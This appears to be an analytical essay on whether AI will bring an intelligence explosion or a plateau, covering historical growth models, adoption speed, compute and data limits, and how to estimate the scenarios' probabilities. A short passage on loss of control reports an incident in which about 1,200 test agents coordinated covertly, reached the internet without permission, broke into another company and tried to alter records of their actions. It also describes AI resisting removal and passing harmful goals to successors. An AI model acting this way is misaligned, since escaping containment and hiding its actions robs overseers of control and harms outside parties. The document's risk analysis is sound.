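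*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) instead uses technology as the measure, and considers a century of progress in a decade. It illustrates this by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic test follows about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If people sped up too, the same history would just run faster. They wouldn't, so the paper also imagines technology advancing at its real pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

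This criterion is hard to check because technical change has no unit. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of technical progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort, but an increase in effort doesn't guarantee results. A better test would be to list in advance the technologies that experts expect over the next hundred years, then see whether most of them arrive within ten. The list would have to cover many fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse would count a century's worth of progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation even if medicine stood still, but a world that had changed only in this way would still be quite recognisable.

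People have lost control of AI when they can no longer stop, correct or replace the systems that make important decisions. AI systems might copy themselves onto other people's computers and resist removal. Control could also be lost without open conflict, if managers still sign off on decisions they don't understand and switching the systems off would cut the power supply. The test in both cases is for someone to order a stop and for others to check whether it works and what harm it causes.

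An incident in July 2026 is an example of a smaller failure. OpenAI was running roughly 1,200 agents on cyber security tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Containment had failed, but people could still make the final decisions. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models.

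The remaining criterion is the collapse of checks on power, meaning that one group can ignore all the courts, elections, rival companies and foreign armies that would otherwise limit it. A government might use AI to replace the officials and soldiers who could have refused an illegal order. The clearest sign is powerful people defying court rulings or votes that go against them, but this sign comes late and may have nothing to do with AI.

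An earlier sign is the gap between the leading AI developer and everyone else. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. If the leader sped up tenfold and the others still took four months to catch up, the gap would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace.

Meeting any one of these criteria would make the world unrecognisable. Only growth has a long historical record, so arguments from history are mostly about growth.

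### Growth after farming and industry

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides economic history into *growth modes*, each with its own constant doubling time. His preferred model has three:

| Mode | Time for world output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
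| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Farming economies grew about 250 times faster than hunting economies, and industrial economies grew about 140 times faster than farming economies. If a new type of economy brought a similar increase in growth rate, world output would double every one to two and a half weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks for a year would grow 67-million-fold, which no physical economy could do.

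The data are too thin for a forecast like this. Hanson has 54 estimates covering two million years, but only two are from before 10,000 BC: a population of about ten thousand in 2,000,000 BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. His hunting mode is therefore based on little more than these two guesses, which alone imply a doubling time of about 220,000 years.

Other models fit nearly as well. Hanson also tries one with four growth modes, in which output doubles every 58 years in the early industrial period and every 15 years after that. Its average error is 1.8 per cent, against 1.7 for the preferred model. Under this model, the next doubling time could be anything from two and a half weeks to four years. A four-year doubling time means growth of 19 per cent a year, just below Cotra's threshold. By December 2000, Hanson had changed "weeks" to "days" in the paper's abstract.

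The preferred model has also failed its first test. It predicted that industry would become dominant in 2020, with growth about halfway between the farming and industrial rates, at 5 to 6 per cent a year and rising, but growth has been closer to 3 per cent.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) also studies growth over many millennia, but fits a single process that can accelerate continuously. Much of the record does look smooth. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since AD 0: roughly 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The pattern breaks after 1975, with the next doubling taking 20 years and the one after it longer.

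*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives even odds of 30 per cent growth by 2043. In simple versions of such models, output becomes infinite. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, avoids this by letting the economy affect its stock of natural resources, so an explosion can end in collapse. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable in the long run rather than as a forecast of riches.

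A comment under the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* explains why a good fit proves little. If a model is just a curve plus an unspecified error, "every model then fits", because the error can account for any distance between the curve and the data.

The likely cause of past acceleration is more informative than the shape of the curve. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. That loop broke when people in rich countries began to have fewer children. Davidson argues that this account explains both the acceleration over 10,000 years and the steady growth of income per head in the leading economies over the last 150 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that output could hardly double much faster than every 10 to 20 years unless fertility changed radically or machines could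 replace human labour.

AI could restore the feedback loop in which a richer economy produces more workers, because chips and robots can be built much faster than parents can raise children. So growth of 30 per cent is possible in principle. It would require AI and robots to do almost all the work that people do now, and we can't infer from the history of farming whether they will.

### Faster algorithms in an ordinary economy

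AI research could speed up while the economy hardly changes. Cunningham and colleagues explain how by distinguishing *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which help to produce everything else people pay for. The research feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities.

Suppose AI becomes superb at making training programs run faster, because a computer can check every attempt within minutes. It improves much less at managing a building site, where good data are scarce and mistakes take months to show. Let algorithmic efficiency double on the accelerating schedule for an $r$ of 1.5, and let each doubling add half as much to broad capability as the one before:

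| Doubling of efficiency | Months it takes | Gain in broad capability | Broad growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 20% | 3.1% |
| 2nd | 4.8 | 10% | 2.0% |
| 3rd | 3.8 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4th | 3.0 | 2.5% | 0.8% |

By the fourth doubling, algorithms are improving twice as fast as at the start, but broad capability is growing at about a quarter of its original rate. If economic output follows broad capability, its growth slows too. Workers on a building site would see a tool that gets slightly better each year, even while progress looked explosive inside the laboratory.

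Cunningham and colleagues give a general condition. Let $G$ be the elasticity that has to exceed 1 for algorithms to accelerate, and let $s$ describe how the benefit to broad capability changes as efficiency rises. Broad capability accelerates only if

$$G + s > 1.$$

In the table, $G$ is 1.33 and $s$ is about −1, so the sum is far too low. If each doubling had added only 10% less than the one before, $s$ would be about −0.15 and both would accelerate.

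Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that real capabilities don't divide so neatly. An acceleration limited to work that computers can check would still reach mathematics, most programming and parts of chemistry. It might produce new materials while messier fields barely advanced. Cunningham and colleagues consider such uneven acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### How long adoption takes

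Even broad capabilities don't raise output until people use them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case for gradual change on this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people can stay in control of AI and that its effects will take decades to spread. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity as one.

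"AI as Normal Technology" separates inventing AI methods from the later stages of building useful products, first using them and spreading them through the economy. Automated research directly speeds up only invention. The later stages depend on how quickly people change their habits, organisations and laws. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took about four decades. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, users also need to learn how a system fails before they can rely on it.

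Evidence from companies fits this account so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. That is less than 0.3 per cent a year, about a hundredth of the extra growth that Davidson's threshold requires. But they were guessing about systems that don't exist yet, and for most of the three years they looked back on, AI could not do long tasks on its own.

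AI adoption can happen within months. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. But an AI company is about the easiest place to adopt AI, because the work is digital, the staff are experts and no regulator has to approve each program, so this doesn't show that hospitals or building firms will adopt it as quickly.

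A better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an electric motor can't redesign a factory, but a capable enough AI system could plan the reorganisation, write the software and train the staff. New firms could also build themselves around AI from the start and take customers from the old ones. That might cut decades to years where firms are free to compete, but it would do less where the delay comes from courts, safety trials or public opposition. Public opposition can slow even the AI industry's own expansion. In the first three months of 2026, local resistance led American developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects.

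### Weak links

Charles Jones, who published the research equation in 1995, gives another reason for slow growth in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Most production involves a series of tasks that depend on one another, so doing some of them much better doesn't help much if the others are still done poorly.

In its simplest form, this is Amdahl's law applied to the whole economy. Suppose every product needs the same tasks in fixed proportions, and workers whom AI frees from one task move to the others. If AI makes a share $s$ of the work $k$ times faster, output rises by a factor of

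$$\frac{1}{1 - s + s/k}.$$

If programming is 2 per cent of the work, making it infinitely fast raises output by only about 2 per cent. To sustain 30 per cent growth for a decade, AI would have to take over about 93 per cent of the work, even if it did that work instantly and for free.

The limit matters more here than in AI research, because the economy has many more tasks that a computer can't do alone. But fixed proportions are too strict an assumption, because people can buy more of what becomes cheap and engineers can redesign products to use less of what is scarce. The calculation also leaves out new machines and new products.

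MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the slowest fields don't set the average rate of technical progress. Scientists with unlimited AI help could also design much better experiments, reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise their estimate of the research effort needed from a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold to allow for the remaining physical limits.

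That adjustment works only if extra thinking can make up for missing equipment. If a drug trial needs two years of observation, no number of additional AI researchers will shorten it. The point about averages is also a weak reply to Jones. Rapid progress in mathematics raises the average across fields without speeding up home building, and housing is a large part of what people spend money on.

Their more serious answer is that robots would strengthen the weak links. They describe an *industrial explosion*, in which AI-controlled robots mine materials, build factories and make more robots, so that human labour no longer limits production. In 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, so an industrial explosion was still some way off. But mass production makes things cheaper. The price of solar panels fell more than 200-fold as installed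 capacity grew more than 100,000-fold, a drop of roughly a quarter each time capacity doubled. If robots followed the same path and learned to do most physical work, Jones's limit would stop mattering. Until then, the limit is a good reason to expect growth to lag well behind AI capabilities.

### Harms, benefits and doubts

Slow adoption limits economic growth from AI more than it protects people from harm. Output rises only when millions of organisations change how they work, but a single group with a capable enough system could do serious damage before then. Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion would increase this danger.

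- Capabilities could outpace society's ability to adapt. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and inject them one patient at a time.
- Humans could lose oversight of AI. As researchers do less of the work, they would have fewer chances to notice problems and would gradually lose the expertise to fix them. An AI system with harmful goals could then pass those goals on to its successors.
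- Checks on power could erode. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and fear of this might lead its rivals to attack first. Inside a country, leaders who had automated the work of government would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

The expected benefits are also large. Chan and colleagues think medical cures could arrive years or decades early, along with technologies such as manufacturing that places individual atoms. Delay would therefore lead to more deaths. But cures have to go through the same trials, factories and clinics as vaccines, so some of the harms could arrive well before the greatest benefits.

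Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the effects might be mild. AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society time to respond. Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, since experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. AI could help with safety research and with adapting to new threats. Rivals might catch up quickly enough to preserve the balance of power, and some new capabilities could favour defenders.

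Several of these reassurances have limits. AI might become superhuman early in fields such as mathematics and cyber security, and in cyber security even a narrow advantage is dangerous. If capabilities spread quickly, no single state or company can dominate, but more people get the means to design a virus. Safety research would benefit only if companies assigned AI systems to it and could trust the results, and Chan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI. The delays from experiments and supply chains are more dependable. They would slow a new weapon that needs a factory as much as a new medicine, but would do little to stop a cyberattack or a political takeover.

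## What a plateau in AI progress would mean

AI could also stop improving, or improve too slowly for an intelligence explosion to follow. People call several different situations a plateau, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

In a *stall*, capabilities stop rising. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), quantifies this scenario. The best AI of 2025 could complete software tasks that take a person about two hours, with a 50% success rate. In the stall scenario, this task length doubles once more to about four hours and then stays there until 2030.

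In a *slowdown*, unlike a stall, capabilities keep rising, but each gain takes longer. In the OECD paper's version, every doubling of task length takes 30 per cent longer than the one before. The first four doublings take about 9, 12, 15 and 20 months, and by mid-2030 AI can do software tasks that take 48 hours of work. That is still a twentyfold increase in task length over five years.

Capabilities can also rise while their economic effects don't, perhaps because adoption is slow. Many people would then think AI progress had plateaued, though strictly it hadn't. GPT-5 scored 99.6 per cent on a mathematics competition for American school pupils, against 42 per cent for the older GPT-4o. But users of LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers, didn't prefer the newer model. Some of the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted suggested that most users never ask questions hard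 enough to reveal the difference.

Governments could deliberately slow or stall AI progress, and public opposition or a collapse in investment could do so unintentionally. Progress might then resume as soon as policy or public or investor sentiment changed, but such a change wouldn't remove a technical limit.

### Why the early data can't settle it

Growth towards a limit often follows an *S-curve*, which starts slowly, becomes steep and then flattens. The simplest example is the logistic curve. With $C$ for capability, $K$ for its ceiling and $k$ for the growth rate far below the ceiling, it is

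$$\frac{\dot C}{C} = k\left(1 - \frac{C}{K}\right).$$

Without the bracket, this would be an exponential. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the bracket lowers the growth rate by only 1 per cent. At half the ceiling, it lowers the growth rate by half. If capability starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, the results look like this:

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
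| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |

The columns differ by no more than about 6 per cent over the first six years, which is well within the error of most measures of AI. Six years later, the largest figure is five times the smallest. Someone with only the first six years of data could fit all three curves about equally well.

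A new method can start a new S-curve of progress just as the old one flattens, and a series of such curves can look like one long exponential. A slowdown is therefore not conclusive evidence of a plateau. To judge whether one is coming, it helps to look at what has been driving progress and whether that can continue.

### Electricity, chips, money and text

Much of AI's progress has come from larger training runs. Compute for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review written for governments by experts from many countries, finds no hard limit that would stop this growth before 2030. It gives two figures for possible growth by then, 125-fold and roughly 3,000-fold, which correspond to three and five years at the fivefold rate.

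Hobbs and colleagues expect electricity to be the first limit to bind, at around 2030. The power that frontier training runs use has grown 2.3-fold a year. On current trends, the largest run in 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts, although the safety report's range is 4 to 16. The United States uses 477 gigawatts on average, so 6 is feasible. Three more years at the same rate would bring a run to 73 gigawatts, or 15 per cent of the American total, which is much harder to imagine. Developers can spread a run over several data centres, as Google did with its Gemini Ultra model. This reduces the load on each local grid but not the total, so they would eventually need either a lot of new generating capacity or more efficient chips.

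The supply of *chips* should last at least as long. A new factory takes three to five years to build, but the estimates in the safety report suggest that production could support a training run in 2030 with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, ten times what the trend requires. Large AI companies can also buy a bigger share of the world's supply. One estimate is that a single company owns between 10 and 40 per cent of data-centre AI chips. Going from 10 to 40 per cent would quadruple a company's stock, but at recent rates that equals less than a year of growth, and a company could do it only once.

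A shortage of capital could also slow AI progress, but it has no predictable date. Computing for a frontier training run costs roughly $500 million, according to the safety report, and the cost of such runs rose 2.8-fold a year between 2015 and 2024. Five more years at that rate would bring the cost to about $86 billion. Investors will pay only if they expect large returns, and they could change their minds in any year, though they haven't so far. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects that year, 77 per cent more than in 2025.

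The hope is that revenue will pay for the growth. Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, faster than the cost of training runs. He warns that much of the recent revenue growth came from Anthropic, which may slow down now that it has caught up with OpenAI. A fall in investment would be the quickest route to a plateau, because it could slow purchases of chips and power at the same time.

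Human-written text is already scarce. The safety report puts the stock of high-quality text on the public internet at about $10^{13}$ tokens, and the largest training sets are approaching that size. Hobbs and colleagues expect data to become a barrier at around the same time as electricity or slightly later. They don't expect it sooner because developers can use other material. Video could supply 100 to 1,000 times as many tokens as text, enough for five to seven and a half years if training sets keep growing at their recent rate of 2.5-fold a year. But a frame of video contains less meaning than a paragraph, and developers would need better ways to train models on it.

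Developers can also have AI write its own training material. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can discard the wrong answers. Where answers are hard to check, mistakes can build up from one generation of models to the next, a problem researchers call *model collapse*. A shortage of data would therefore probably slow progress more in strategy and open-ended science than in programming.

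### A gain that laboratories can make only once

In the past two years, laboratories have shifted a lot of compute into *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training on problems with checkable answers. They started with almost no compute in this stage, so they could increase the amount quickly. OpenAI claimed that it used ten times as much for its o3 model as for o1, which it had released four months earlier. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that this pace could continue only until 2026, when reinforcement learning would be using most of the available training compute. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

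Ord's case for a slowdown rests on this limit. In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* he argues that reinforcement learning is also an inefficient use of compute. He takes his figures from OpenAI's charts of scores on the same mathematics competition. Giving o1 100 times more thinking compute raised its score from around 20 per cent to 80. According to the online version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66. Each tenfold increase in training therefore produced about half the gain of a tenfold increase in thinking. Matching two tenfold increases in thinking would take four in training, or 10,000 times as much compute.

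A drawback of longer thinking is that the company pays for it every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once. Ord suspects that the cost of the tasks AI agents can do is growing even faster than the length of those tasks. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from early 2026, he estimates that reinforcement learning could still grow about tenfold before it matched the first stage of training, and perhaps another tenfold after that. He therefore expected only a bit of slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+", but did not predict a stall. He guesses that growth in compute will matter perhaps half as much as it used to, unless someone finds a new way to use it.

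Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes both parts of the argument. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, so the 10,000-fold figure depends on reading slopes from a few points. A better training algorithm can also make the slope much steeper, and in one small-scale study the slope more than doubled. Running costs are also falling. Reaching about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and only 5 million in December. Each token was more expensive, but the total cost still fell to a third in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year.

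Epoch AI's reply is convincing about costs, which probably won't stay high for long, but the gain is still a one-off. However efficient reinforcement learning becomes, laboratories can't again increase its share of their compute a hundredfold. Future progress will depend more on better algorithms, which again raises the question of how much AI can speed up its own research.

### A ceiling for the present method

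Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, don't think that more compute or more efficient training would be enough. LeCun thinks large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He argues that a system trained mainly on text can't learn enough about how the physical world works to plan and act in it. Marcus has long argued that neural networks are reliable only in cases similar to the examples they learned from, and that AI also needs explicit, rule-based reasoning.

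The best argument for a plateau is that today's models need a vast number of examples to learn a new skill, while a person can often learn one from a few attempts. Models can improve for years, with smoothly rising scores, in fields where examples are plentiful or a computer can generate them. Progress would falter only when most of the remaining work involved situations that are new each time, which may make up a large part of science, management and everyday life. More compute wouldn't help much then, because the examples the models needed wouldn't exist.

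Some evidence fits this. Hobbs and colleagues report that models still do poorly on systematic reasoning unlike anything in their training data, and that gains from reinforcement learning seem to carry over to other tasks less well than gains from the first stage of training. Ord thinks benchmarks have become less representative of general ability because laboratories train hardest on the checkable tasks they care about. The length of a drive that self-driving cars could complete without human intervention doubled every 20 months, while the length of software tasks that AI could complete doubled every seven.

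Other evidence doesn't fit so well. Researchers who examined the inner workings of models found that they form new abstract concepts and use them to make predictions, which is more than memorising. The length of simulated robotic-arm tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every six months, about as fast as for software tasks, though it started at under two minutes. It would also be odd to describe the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem as recall. But computers can check mathematical answers, and even Naam expects AI to become superhuman in mathematics.

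The dispute is about whether the skill models gain from training in fields with checkable answers carries over to other fields. Salvaggio argues that it doesn't necessarily, and that AI research requires abilities this training doesn't supply. If he is right, the present method could reach its limit before it automates the research needed to replace it. But that limit would apply only to language models, not to AI as a whole. LeCun wants to build systems that learn how the world behaves, and if they worked, a plateau might end abruptly.

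### How governments plan for a plateau

The safety report adopts the OECD paper's four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. Both documents treat all four as plausible. Hobbs and colleagues decline to give probabilities in the OECD paper, which was published on 3 February 2026 and doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

The stall scenario resembles the history of passenger aircraft speeds, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises sharply near the speed of sound. The slowdown scenario resembles the history of antibiotics, where a run of discoveries from the 1940s to the 1960s used up what existing methods could easily find. Antibiotics are the better comparison because nobody has identified anything like a sound barrier for AI. The OECD paper's objections to the stall scenario also favour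 a slowdown. Some useful new algorithms will almost certainly turn up in five years, and larger training runs would still bring some improvement even if the returns were disappointing.

The OECD paper's stall scenario was out of date almost as soon as it was published. It uses information up to October 2025 and assumes that AI stops improving once it can do software tasks that take people four hours. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of scenarios for British policymakers, cites a METR estimate of 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD paper appeared. Even the OECD paper's acceleration scenario would have reached less than five hours by then. The METR estimate covers only software tasks, at a 50 per cent success rate, and estimates for such long tasks are imprecise. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the OECD paper describes.

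AI progress slows in two of the British set's five scenarios. In "Slow Burn", few organisations adopt AI, the economy gains little and security measures contain most of the harm. In "Open Frontier", capable AI is widely available, many people lose their jobs and security measures struggle to contain the harm. Capabilities develop at a similar pace in both, so civil servants would have to prepare for very different futures even if they knew AI progress would slow.

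### How earlier predictions turned out

People have predicted a plateau several times during the current AI boom. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out. The best-known predictions came in late 2024. That November, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up the first stage of training had levelled off.

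OpenAI's next very large model, GPT-4.5, seemed to bear him out. OpenAI released it in February 2025 at $150 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-4o, but LMArena's users preferred an updated GPT-4o, and OpenAI later discontinued GPT-4.5. According to the safety report, its technical gains were in line with *scaling laws*, the patterns relating a model's performance to its size, data and compute. Scaling still improved the model, but customers didn't value the improvement enough to justify the cost.

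Overall progress didn't slow down. Laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and longer thinking, and the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time doubled roughly every three months, from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Todd notes that Epoch AI dates the start of a faster trend to early 2024, just when people were saying that the old method had stopped working. Even the narrower claim about larger models now looks doubtful. Claude Mythos, which greatly raised Anthropic's scores in 2026, was probably about five times the size of its predecessor, judging by its price.

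Forecasts of acceleration have missed too. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes an intelligence explosion in 2027. By Naam's account, it implied that by July 2026 the best AI would complete 11-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was three hours, and Naam's conversion from Epoch AI's capability index gives about four for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same conversion gives 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, so on benchmarks the forecast may have been only two months early. The forecast was far too high for OpenAI's internal research tasks, where the July figure was about 15 minutes. Naam accepts that these tasks differ from METR's, but they are closer to the work an intelligence explosion would require. Vinge's thirty-year forecast is a clearer miss, since it expired in 2023.

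The failed predictions of a plateau are weaker evidence against the next prediction than they seem. If progress follows an S-curve, anyone who predicts every year that it will flatten will be wrong every year until it does. The 2024 episode showed that a limit on one method is little evidence of a limit on the whole field while laboratories have other methods to try. Ord's forecast allows for this because it covers all the current ways of using more compute. The slight slowdown he expected in 2026 didn't appear at Anthropic, where progress was still 1.4 times as fast as before even after he corrected for the size of Mythos. But his main prediction is about 2027 and later.

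### If the best models stopped improving today

After 1960, passenger aircraft got hardly any faster, but air travel kept growing for decades as it became cheaper and airlines opened new routes. AI could likewise keep spreading after progress stalls. In their stall scenario, Hobbs and colleagues assume that companies would keep building products from existing models and finding new users for them.

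Existing models are cheap compared with people. Todd estimates that AI can do a coding task that would take a person an hour and cost $30 for about $0.30. For expensive tasks, prices could fall much further. In an example from Epoch AI, a job that AI can at first do only for $50,000 would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two if costs fell tenfold a year. Prices might fall more slowly in a plateau, because the research that makes models cheaper overlaps with the research that makes them better. Small models trained to imitate large ones also tend to be less reliable outside benchmarks.

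There would be plenty of computing power to run existing AI models. Research and development accounts for most of what AI companies spend on compute, and if research stopped producing better models, they could use many of those chips to serve customers instead. Todd estimates that the world's AI chips could do the work of about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities. That is a rough guess, and GPT-5 is far from a complete substitute for a worker, but it gives an idea of how much of today's capability is still unused.

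Even if AI stopped improving, some effects of existing systems would take years to arrive. The safety report estimates that medical AI which matches doctors' diagnoses in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use it widely. On that schedule, systems that passed research tests in 2026 would reach most patients between 2029 and 2031. Explosive economic growth would remain very unlikely, but programming, customer service and other office work could still change a lot.

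The dangers would also spread. The Government Office for Science warns that cyberattacks, the misuse of scientific knowledge and people's dependence on AI could cause serious harm without dramatic improvements in capability. A plateau would also let slower developers catch up. If open models trail the best closed ones by four months and the leaders stop improving, within about four months anyone could download a model nearly as good as the best in the world, and nobody could withdraw it. Defenders would at least know what capabilities they faced, and they could spend years fixing software and training staff without facing more capable attackers every few months.

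## How probable each scenario is

People who want others to take an intelligence explosion or a plateau seriously often say that its probability isn't zero. This can mean that the scenario is logically possible, that no good model excludes it, or that it is likely enough to matter. Nearly all the real disagreement is about the last of these.

### What "nonzero" can mean

Logical possibility is a very low bar. The statistician Dennis Lindley argued that nobody should give a probability of exactly zero to anything short of a contradiction. He called this *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. The reason lies in Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after seeing evidence $E$:

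$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

If the prior probability of a hypothesis, $P(H)$, is zero, no evidence can raise it. Someone who gave an intelligence explosion a prior of zero could watch one happen and still not believe in it. This is a reason to give an intelligence explosion a probability above zero, but that probability could be tiny. Lindley's own example was a moon made of green cheese, for which he thought one in a million was enough.

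The claim about models is stronger, but taken literally it is false. In the pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis, where experiments have to grow along with the largest models, software alone can't produce an explosion, and nobody has shown that version to be wrong. Other credible models do allow an explosion, including the standard research equation with an $r$ above 1. Credible models also allow a plateau. Chan and colleagues describe a coherent pathway to an explosion that fits the existing evidence, but they don't put a probability on it, and Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they consider it far from certain.

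To say whether a scenario is likely enough to matter, someone has to define it, give it a date and estimate a number.

### A chain of conditions

A common way to estimate a scenario's probability is to break the scenario into steps. The probabilities below are invented and only illustrate the method.

- By 2040, AI can do all the work of AI research: 40 per cent.
- Given that, the returns to research effort are above 1: 50 per cent.
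- Given both, no bottleneck stops the acceleration early: 40 per cent.
- Given all of that, the economy, institutions or balance of power change drastically: 50 per cent.

Multiplying them gives $0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.04$, or 4 per cent.

A change to any one number changes the result in proportion. If the chance of full automation is 20 per cent instead of 40, the result falls to 2 per cent, and if it is 60, the result rises to 6. Raising or lowering any of the other three by half has exactly the same effect. Being wrong about several at once matters much more. Suppose all four numbers are off by half, each in one direction or the other:

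| Numbers that should be half as large again | Numbers that should be half as large | Combinations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.75% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2.25% |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 6.75% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 20.25% |

Fourteen of the sixteen combinations fall between 0.75 and 6.75 per cent, but the two extremes are 81 times apart. Each extreme is also more likely than one in sixteen, because the errors tend to be correlated. Someone who overestimates AI's research ability will probably also underestimate the bottlenecks.

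Each probability after the first must be estimated as if the earlier steps have already happened. For example, the probability of a path without bottlenecks is 40 per cent once AI does all the research and returns are above 1. It might be only 20 per cent in general, because that figure includes cases where AI never automates research, probably because something got in its way. Using the 20 per cent figure would count the same obstacles twice and cut the result from 4 per cent to 2 per cent.

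Some people leave steps out of such chains, which makes their estimate too high. Someone who stops after full automation and returns above 1 gets 20 per cent, which is five times too high by these numbers if they treat it as the chance of an unrecognisable world. Others keep adding steps, each with a modest-sounding probability, until the estimate is too low. Ten steps at 70 per cent each, for example, come to less than 3 per cent.

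It is easy to underestimate the probability of an AI scenario by multiplying the odds of its steps, because the odds of each step should assume that the earlier ones have happened. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. With even odds at each, Trump's chance was about 2 per cent. But a candidate who has survived five stages is much stronger than he looked at the start, so even odds at the sixth were too low. Similarly, if AI had automated all AI research by 2035, most of us would have to revise our estimates for the later steps.

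A chain also covers only one route to an unrecognisable world. Faster chip production could lead there too, as could a narrow system that gave one state a decisive military advantage, even if AI never did all of its own research. The total probability is the 4 per cent plus the chance of those other routes.

### Confidence in a sceptical model

Suppose someone finds Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version convincing and is 80 per cent sure that it is right. Under that model, the probability of a software-driven explosion is zero. Suppose also that the probability is 20 per cent if the model is wrong. With $w$ for the confidence in the sceptical model and $p$ for the probability under the alternative, the total is

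$$P = w \times 0 + (1-w)\,p,$$

which is $0.2 \times 0.2$, or 4 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence the total is 1 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 0.2 per cent. To get down to one in a million, the sceptic would have to be 99.9995 per cent sure of the model, and nobody should be that sure of an economic model fitted to a few years of data.

The same arithmetic limits how confident people who expect an intelligence explosion can be. Someone who gives 80 per cent weight to a model in which an explosion is 90 per cent likely, and the other 20 per cent to a model that rules one out, gets an overall probability of 72 per cent.

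A model's weight should depend on whether it correctly predicts things that its rivals got wrong. Giving every frightening model a fixed probability, say 5 per cent, just because someone has written it down would make the answer depend on how many models people invent. The best test in this dispute would be an experiment that randomly assigns labour and compute, but no laboratory has published one.

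### Past technologies and present mechanisms

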